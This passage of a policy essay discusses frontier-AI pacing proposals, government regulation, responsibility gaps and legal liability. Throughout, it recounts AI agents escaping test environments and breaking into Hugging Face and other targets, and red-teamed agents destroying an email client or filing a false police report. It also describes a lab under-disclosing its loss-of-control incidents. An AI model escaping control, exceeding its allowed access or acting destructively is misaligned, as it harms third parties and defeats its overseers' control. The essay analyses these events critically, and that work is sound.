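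The proposal lacks the details that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to those that didn't. In the race model, an agreement without those checks would tempt every team to cheat.

OpenAI does suggest a measure, perplexity, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Lower numbers mean better predictions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes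 a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute, because AI companies keep getting more out of the same computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could keep making its model more capable through more of that training, and the limit would encourage it to do so. He also thinks loss is easy to game. These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but OpenAI's scheme would combine it with other measurements.

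Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In the race model, that kind of knowledge usually raises the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs. Publication therefore makes most sense if it leads to an agreement that somebody enforces.

Amodei suggests checking compliance by embedding outside evaluators in each company, with access like an employee's, much as regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

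### What governments could forbid

Governments can bind every company in their territory, including unwilling ones. In the United States, none of the main proposals to do this had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, including the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

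Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This requirement could block a release, but it may come too late for dangers that arise inside companies. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. A rule on release would also do little to slow automated research, since a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would cover this gap.

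Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which is small compared with its spending commitments. Losing the European market would be far more serious.

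On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over their agents' break-ins during tests. The cases may show how far the law reaches. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could keep a finished model off the market but do little about how a company develops it.

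### Public opinion and the case for not building it

Most Americans would like AI companies to slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Neither question was about whether companies should stop altogether. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but voters can decide that only through the laws their governments pass.

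In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues for stopping before human-level AI and explains how governments could do it. He thinks AGI would take power away from the people who built it and could end civilisation. In one sense not building it is easy, because the only known method requires enormous and expensive computations. But competition makes it very hard for anyone to stop alone, so governments would have to stop companies, and then agree with each other to stop themselves. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, defined as precisely as possible, and regulate the less dangerous systems that already exist. The prohibition would have to be international, because a developer could escape a national ban by moving.

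Aguirre proposes enforcing the agreement by controlling the chips. Software is easy to copy and carry across borders, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and easy to count. They can also include security features like those that make a stolen phone useless. A chip could be built to work only in an approved location, or to connect only to approved chips, which would limit how many could work together. It could also need a new licence after each small amount of computing, so a regulator could turn off a model by withholding the licence.

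This is more concrete than most proposals, but millions of AI chips already exist, and many may lack these features. Better algorithms could also let developers do more with chips that the rules don't cover. Whoever issued the licences could turn off a rival's AI as easily as a dangerous one.

### The case against stopping

Opponents of a halt argue that delay costs lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rough calculation shows how much weight this can bear. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces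 the chance of extinction by more than

30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a 5% chance, so a delay that removed a sixth of that risk would meet this threshold. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand should reject the delay. The calculation leaves out illness, poverty and future generations. Its most important assumption is that waiting makes AI safer.

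Waiting could increase the risk if it gave the lead to someone less careful. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" mainly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Every competitor can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody stops even if all of them would prefer to. The argument has some force against a halt by one company or country, but much less against an agreement that all sides can verify.

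Amodei wants to slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, answers in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. His plan differs from Amodei's mostly because they disagree about how long alignment will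 take, which nobody can reliably estimate. Lifland's plan also depends on noticing in time that negotiations have failed, and a rival would have good reason to keep talking while it caught up.

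## Who is morally responsible for what such machines do

If companies and governments keep building more capable machines, some of those machines will probably do harm that nobody intended. Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine does serious harm, there may be nobody who deserves blame for it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has three premises:

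1. People deserve blame for an event only if they had enough control over it and could have known what would happen.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack this control and knowledge when it comes to the machine's particular acts.
3. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

If all three are true, a learning machine can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

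Ordinary machines seldom create such a gap, because buyers can learn from the operating manual what to expect. A buyer who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible for anything the manual didn't lead the buyer to expect. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. Nobody instructed the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but Matthias thinks a statistical guarantee doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular failure. A better programmer could not simply have removed the errors, because they are part of how such a machine learns.

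Matthias says little to defend the third premise. Sparrow defends it in *Killer Robots* (2007), which applies the argument to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime. Sparrow notes that the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander accepted a risk, as commanders do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the commander didn't control the choice. Sparrow argues that punishing the aircraft would require it to suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that anyone would find morally important.

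Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Since he believes that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use the weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic and that morality and law will have to adapt.

### Answering for the risk

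The argument concludes too quickly that people who can't control each of a machine's acts can't control the harm it does. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but still deserves blame for the bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls that a different point, but it may be most of what an injured person wants to know.

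Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame. The vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her and, if anything, knowing about it gave her a reason to take more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone involved took proper care. He challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when that happens, and why the machine's autonomy would then be what removes the blame.

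The attack on Hugging Face fits Königs's account better than Matthias's. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen the target, but the company had reduced its usual safeguards and its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that a bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if its makers kept the risk as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because nobody has established what reasonable care means for AI in the way that engineers have for bridges. That is a good reason not to treat the matter as settled, but it doesn't help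 the makers much, because a company that releases a powerful machine without knowing what reasonable care would involve is knowingly taking a risk with other people's lives.

### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the responsibility gap is at least four separate gaps. The table applies their categories to the earlier example, in which a hospital's AI agent cancels orders for a rarely used drug and a patient then dies.

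| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Nobody could have predicted the cancelled orders |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to others | The manager can't tell the family why the agent cancelled the drug |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A public hospital relies on a supplier that keeps its software secret |
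| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | The developers thought only about cutting waste |

These gaps need different remedies. A contract requiring the supplier to open its records could help the hospital explain itself to the public, even if the records identified no one who deserved blame. Sacking the manager might satisfy the family's wish for a culprit but leave them not knowing why the patient died. The gap in active responsibility is the only one that exists before the death, so closing it could have saved the patient.

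### Whether a gap does any harm

One worry about responsibility gaps is that people have less reason to be careful if they can't deserve blame for what a machine does. Königs answers that careless people still deserve blame, so people still have that reason to be careful. This answer works only if outsiders can tell who was careless. To judge an AI company, they need evidence of what its staff knew and when, and the company controls much of it.

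Königs also rejects Sparrow's view that killing people when no one is responsible treats them "like vermin". He thinks saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, so a lack of respect is at best a weak reason against autonomous weapons, though he accepts there may be other reasons to avoid them. This seems right, but he is less convincing when he suggests that armies could show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, because neither would help a grieving family understand why their relative died.

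Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words. Königs defines a gap as a case where, because a machine acted autonomously, nobody deserves blame. He says that if the definition also required blame to be appropriate, he would deny that gaps exist.

Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* welcomes some gaps in responsibility. A doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets the last bed might reasonably be glad to leave the choice to a machine. But an official could also use a machine to avoid responsibility for choosing which protesters to arrest. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates such gaps, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process. That flexibility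 can help people identify who ought to answer for a new kind of harm, but it could also help them blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

### Volunteering to answer

If nobody is responsible for what a machine does, perhaps somebody could agree to be. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot did. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, rejects the idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in this way. He argues that people can instead make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. His version is more plausible, because nobody becomes guilty of something just by offering to be, whereas a general can promise to explain a robot's attack to the victims'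 families.

In a later article, *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that many people are answerable whether they volunteer or not. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he called it bad luck and refused to speak to the parents. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything the duty required. When a self-driving lorry kills someone, those answerable could include the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

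Kiener's conclusion contradicts Matthias less directly than it seems to, because owing an explanation is different from deserving blame. The driver owes the parents an explanation because it would be wrong to treat him as either a murderer or a bystander. But when many people owe a family an explanation, each may leave it to the others, a problem Kiener acknowledges is hard to deal with in practice.

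### From blame to control

In 2023, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp recast the problem as one of control, arguing that people should build autonomous machines only if the machines keep risk at a morally acceptable level. Harm from a machine that meets this standard may be nobody's fault. If the machine falls short, the blame belongs to those who designed, made or regulated it. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) replaces the old concept with "epistemic" gaps, which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better records might show the hospital who had changed the agent's instructions, but they would not help staff who had no way to stop the agent.

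Controlling an AI agent is difficult because it may take thousands of small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a researcher whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but reviewing its work at the end of the month could be too late. They propose that before the agent starts, she set its rules and values and specify when it must consult her, then revise these instructions after inspecting what it did. Because she had this chance to take precautions, she must answer for the results even if she was not at fault. But the scheme depends on the agent following its instructions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not follow theirs.

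### Responsibility spread over many hands

Even before AI, large organisations could leave nobody to blame, because each member contributed only a little to the result. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands", and AI agents add more contributors. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. In one case, an agent disabled its entire email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The person who made the request, the owner who gave the agent such wide access and the company that trained the model could each blame the others.

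Even a small committee can produce the problem. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release an AI system. The rules require them to release it if it is secure, well tested and easy to shut down. They decide each of these points by majority vote.

| | Secure? | Well tested? | Easy to shut down? | Own view of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
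| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules require release |

All three managers think the system is unfit for release, yet their votes lead to its release. If someone then steals it, Ben and Chloe misjudged its security. If it turns out to be hard to shut down, Ana and Ben were wrong about that. Each manager can be held responsible for part of the decision, but nobody seems to be responsible for all of it.

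*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a 2018 result by Braham and van Hees about decisions of this kind. Braham and van Hees count people as responsible for an outcome if they failed to take the action most effective in preventing it. Ana, for example, could have blocked the release by also voting "no" on testing, although she would have had to misstate her opinion. Responsibility is "fragmented" when different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. Braham and van Hees proved that, in this setting, any procedure with neither gaps nor fragmented responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision.

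The result implies that clear responsibility has a drawback. If Ana alone decided, everyone would know whom to blame, but she could ignore Ben's doubts about testing. A company might reasonably accept some fragmented responsibility to avoid that, particularly since concentrated power is itself one of the dangers of advanced AI.

The proof doesn't cover every way of making decisions. Jiang and Naumov show that procedures in which people act in a fixed order can sometimes avoid both gaps and duplicated responsibility. They also explain how a badly designed rule can create a gap. In many American states, a death-row prisoner with no other legal options escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor agree. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone. Similarly, if a company required two executives to agree to halt a dangerous experiment, each would have an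 excuse for letting it continue. Allowing either executive to halt it alone would remove that excuse.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

An individual researcher can offer a similar excuse, that if they refused to do this work, the company would hire somebody else and the result would be the same. An example in Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) shows what is wrong with it. Two factories on a river each dump 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill all the fish. Neither could have saved the fish by holding back, so neither is responsible on a strict test that asks whether one party could have guaranteed a different outcome. But if the excuse worked for the factories, there would be less guilt when two factories each dump enough to kill the fish than when only one does.

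Another way to measure responsibility avoids this result. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a formula in which a contributor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that contribution would make the difference. Each factory gets ½, because one other factory would have to stop first. With three such factories, each gets ⅓. These numbers measure causal involvement and are not shares of blame, which also depends on what people knew and what duties they had. A researcher with a hundred possible replacements would get a very small number, but could still deserve serious blame for knowingly building something reckless.

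The river example also shows what a refusal can achieve. Suppose the factory owners decide one after the other, and the first holds back. The second owner can now save the fish, and so can no longer say they would have died anyway. A researcher who refuses to work on a project may not stop it, but each refusal likewise weakens that excuse for those who remain.

Whether someone else would do the work still matters when a researcher is deciding whether to resign. Resigning may achieve little if an equally good replacement could start immediately. But replacements are often less capable and slower to start, especially for the few people who lead important projects. A better argument for staying is that someone less careful would take over. This can justify staying only if the researcher actually makes the work safer and would leave if that became impossible. Even then, it doesn't excuse whatever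 the researcher does in the meantime.

Norbert Wiener, who had warned about machines that do exactly what people ask, thought scientists were responsible for whom they gave their ideas to. For that reason, in a letter that *The Atlantic* published in January 1947, he refused to give an engineer working on guided missiles a copy of one of his wartime papers, though he accepted that the engineer could get it elsewhere with enough effort. In his 1960 essay on automation, he added that scientists must use their full imagination to work out where new powers may lead, and should not assume that faster progress is always better.

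This is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, and they describe two ways of failing at it. A manager may believe that her product benefits the public and that reducing its harms is somebody else's job. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know the law but lack the training to follow it, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. Wiener's advice helps the manager more than the soldiers, because people who already know their duty need time, training and protection from retaliation to act on it.

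A researcher's duties depend on what they can find out and change. A junior engineer who notices a dangerous fault should report it and keep reporting it if nobody responds. A chief scientist who can stop the project has much greater duties. Neither can reasonably claim ignorance of risks that their field has discussed for decades.

### Whether the machine could be responsible

A human-level machine would be a more plausible candidate for blame than Matthias's lift. It could predict the effects of its actions, give reasons for them and understand why people objected. But human-level intelligence is defined by the work a machine can do, so a machine could have it without being able to suffer. Sparrow argues that nobody could punish such a machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that a machine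 whose suffering mattered morally would defeat the purpose of robot armies, because its destruction would be as serious as a soldier's death.

Someone who thinks blame requires only an understanding of moral reasons might hold a machine responsible much sooner, but that would not clear its makers of responsibility. A person who hires a killer shares the guilt although the killer acts freely, which suggests that Sparrow is wrong to assume that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does.

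Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, try to avoid these questions. They treat personhood as a divisible bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical reasons. A society could then sanction an AI agent without giving it a vote or deciding whether it was conscious. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it did harm, there might be no person to hold responsible. Maritime law deals with a similar problem when shipowners live abroad or hide behind shell companies, by letting a court seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or shut down its software, provided the agent had a fixed identity, such as an entry in a register.

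The proposal could be useful for machines without owners, but it provides only something to seize and does not identify anyone to blame. The threat of seizure gives a ship's owner a reason to be careful, but it would change an ownerless agent's behaviour only if the agent acted to protect its money or its continued operation. A copy might also carry on elsewhere after the agent was seized. Where owners exist, they could let an agent with very little money take responsibility for their risks. Leibo and his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in who bears such duties, though they apply the idea mainly to agents whose owners are dead or impossible to identify.

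### When the harm can't be undone

Blame after an accident is useful partly because it makes people more careful next time. Victims also learn who wronged them and can often seek compensation. These benefits depend on people surviving the accident and having another chance to be careful.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the deterrent weakens. Let p be the chance that a project ends in disaster, q the chance that people could still hold the builders to account afterwards, and B the cost to the builders if they did. The cost of blame that the builders should expect is

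p × q × B

Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and the blame its builders would then face counts as a penalty of 1,000 on a scale where success is worth 100 to them. If they are certain to be held accountable after a disaster, the expected penalty is 50, half the value of success. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that accountability survives the disaster, the expected penalty falls to 5. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them accountable, so the threat of blame does not deter them, however large the penalty. The builders might still hold back for fear of their own deaths, but that fear gives them no reason to count anyone else's.

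Someone can deserve blame for taking a risk even if no harm results. A driver who speeds past a school deserves blame even if no child is in the road. Likewise, people can blame a company for taking an unacceptable risk while there is still time to make it stop, as long as they know about the risk. Duties to test, disclose and seek outside judgement are therefore more important than deciding who was at fault afterwards.

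The comparison with bridges also has limits. Simpson and Müller hold that if engineers can't make a robot meet a strict safety standard, "the best we can do is good enough". That may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a collapsed bridge, because engineers can study the wreckage and build a better one. If the worst outcome is permanent loss of control, the best anyone can do may still be far too dangerous, and the people who know this have a duty not to build the machine yet.

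## Who is legally liable for the harm

Courts can make a company pay for harm even if nobody deserves moral blame for it, but they can't make the machine pay. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that the law treats AI as an object, not a person, wherever the question has been decided. When an object does harm, courts normally look for a person or company behind it, as they do with a faulty car or a dog that bites. With an autonomous agent, it can be hard to say who that is and what a victim has to prove.

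### The main legal routes

| Route | Who usually brings the case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured party | The defendant's carelessness caused the harm |
| Product liability | The injured party | A defect in a product caused the harm |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The injured party | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm |
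| Public nuisance | A public authority | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares |
| Criminal law | A prosecutor | The defendant did something forbidden, usually knowingly or on purpose |

Liability rules differ between countries and between American states. In negligence cases, American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the hospital whose AI agent cancelled orders for a rarely used drug could have had a pharmacist check every cancellation for $1,000 a year, and that this would have removed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a death for which a court would award $5 million. The check would have prevented $5,000 of expected harm a year, so by this test the hospital was careless to go without it.

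The agent's developer may have been careless too, if it knew that its agents tended to treat rarely used supplies as waste. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares such a developer to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). But the victim has to prove what the developer knew, and the developer holds most of the evidence. In many places, negligence law also provides little or no compensation for purely financial losses. If an agent shut down a payment network for a day, thousands of shops could lose sales and have no claim.

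Product liability avoids some of these problems because the victim has to show that the product was defective, not that its maker was careless. In practice the difference can be small, because American courts often call a design defective only if the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether the maker took enough care. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over harm from ChatGPT claims negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, so it does not rely on one theory, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Product liability suits the case of the hospital's agent, which somebody sold, but it is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face, since most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

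Anyone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. To decide whether an activity qualifies, American courts generally ask whether it is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Writing ordinary software would not qualify, but running thousands of agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards might, though no court is known to have said so. If a company argued in its defence that the agents escaped despite every reasonable precaution, it would be helping to prove that the activity was abnormally dangerous.

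Owners of wild animals are also strictly liable in many places, and a group at Harvard wants to build AI law on similar lines. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their scheme, which borrows from medieval English law and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. The scheme treats a city's advice chatbot as a Pomeranian and a system that prioritises emergency patients as a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An openly shared model that thousands of people have modified is a fox. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves, which medieval communities set out to eliminate. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf problem, but the agents were closer to pit bulls because everyone could identify their owner.

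### Why criminal law fits badly

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and an AI agent has none that the law recognises. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that the published reports would be close to a signed confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee told the agents to break in, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

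An American appeals court touched on this problem in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops for its users. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court held that under the hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the agent. That leaves open which person does it. A court convicted Robert Morris, whose program crippled part of the early internet in 1988, although he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris had chosen to send his program into other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have made that choice.

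Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. Kajunju thinks that by the third or fourth incident, a company is acting knowingly. That probably stretches "knowingly" too far, because knowing that agents might break into a system is different from knowing that they are doing it. The argument better supports recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against reckless testing. The FBI's director has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes.

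In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent with a lawful goal and a credit card could hire people online to do separate errands that together make up a crime. The workers might not know about the crime, and the agent's user might not have intended it. Krook proposes new offences that don't depend on intent, including strict liability for developers whose systems cause public harm. Such offences would close the gap in liability, but they would also allow the state to convict people who had done nothing blameworthy. Many lawyers accept that when the penalty is a fine, but not when it is prison.

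### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC, and up to a hundred others whom the state may name later. California makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Public nuisance law traditionally covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. The second claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it ran those tests.

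California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed protections that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint lists other targets, including Australian government websites. In it, California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, redacted documents and information that was already public. No court has ruled on these allegations.

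The state is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The two named defendants would owe a combined $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted, or $5 billion if each of a million misled users did. Court orders about how OpenAI tests models could matter more to a company of its size than either sum.

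OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had brought a similar claim under the same state law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

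The most important question in California's case is whether OpenAI should have expected agents with these abilities to escape from this test and attack somebody. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that AI agents sometimes cheat, but nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face on a particular day in July. Negligence law usually requires only that the defendant should have foreseen the general kind of harm. If courts applied that standard here, a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it had not predicted exactly what its agent did. That would make the argument for a responsibility gap much weaker in practice.

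Pusateri's point about other labs could hurt OpenAI on this question, because a problem everyone has is easier to foresee. But most of the other companies disclosed their incidents after the attack, so those disclosures are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known beforehand. Pusateri's point wouldn't be a complete defence either. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although hardly any tugs had them.

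The case could also end without an answer, because the two sides could settle, or California could win by proving that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, whether or not the attack was foreseeable. The nuisance claim is also uncertain because courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against a maker of opioid painkillers.

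Bonta said at a press conference that he rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The law already supports his position, but it is still uncertain what the people behind the machines were required to do and how much they can be made to pay.

### When the damage exceeds what the developer owns

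Liability makes companies careful only up to the amount they could lose. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that risk.

| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss with it | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
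| Cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion |

By Judge Hand's test, the developer would be negligent to skip the precaution. It would still be $0.75 billion better off skipping it, because bankruptcy wipes out 95% of the bill. Economists call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Making liability strict doesn't help, since the developer would owe more often but could never pay more than it has. In general, a developer that cares only about money will take a precaution costing c if

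Δp × min(D, W) > c

where Δp is the reduction in risk, D is the damage and W is what the developer is worth. Here W would have to be at least $2 trillion. The real incentive could be stronger, because executives also care about their reputations and their own safety, or weaker, because some of the damage would never reach a court. Victims may be unable to prove where an attack came from, and after the very worst disasters there may be no courts.

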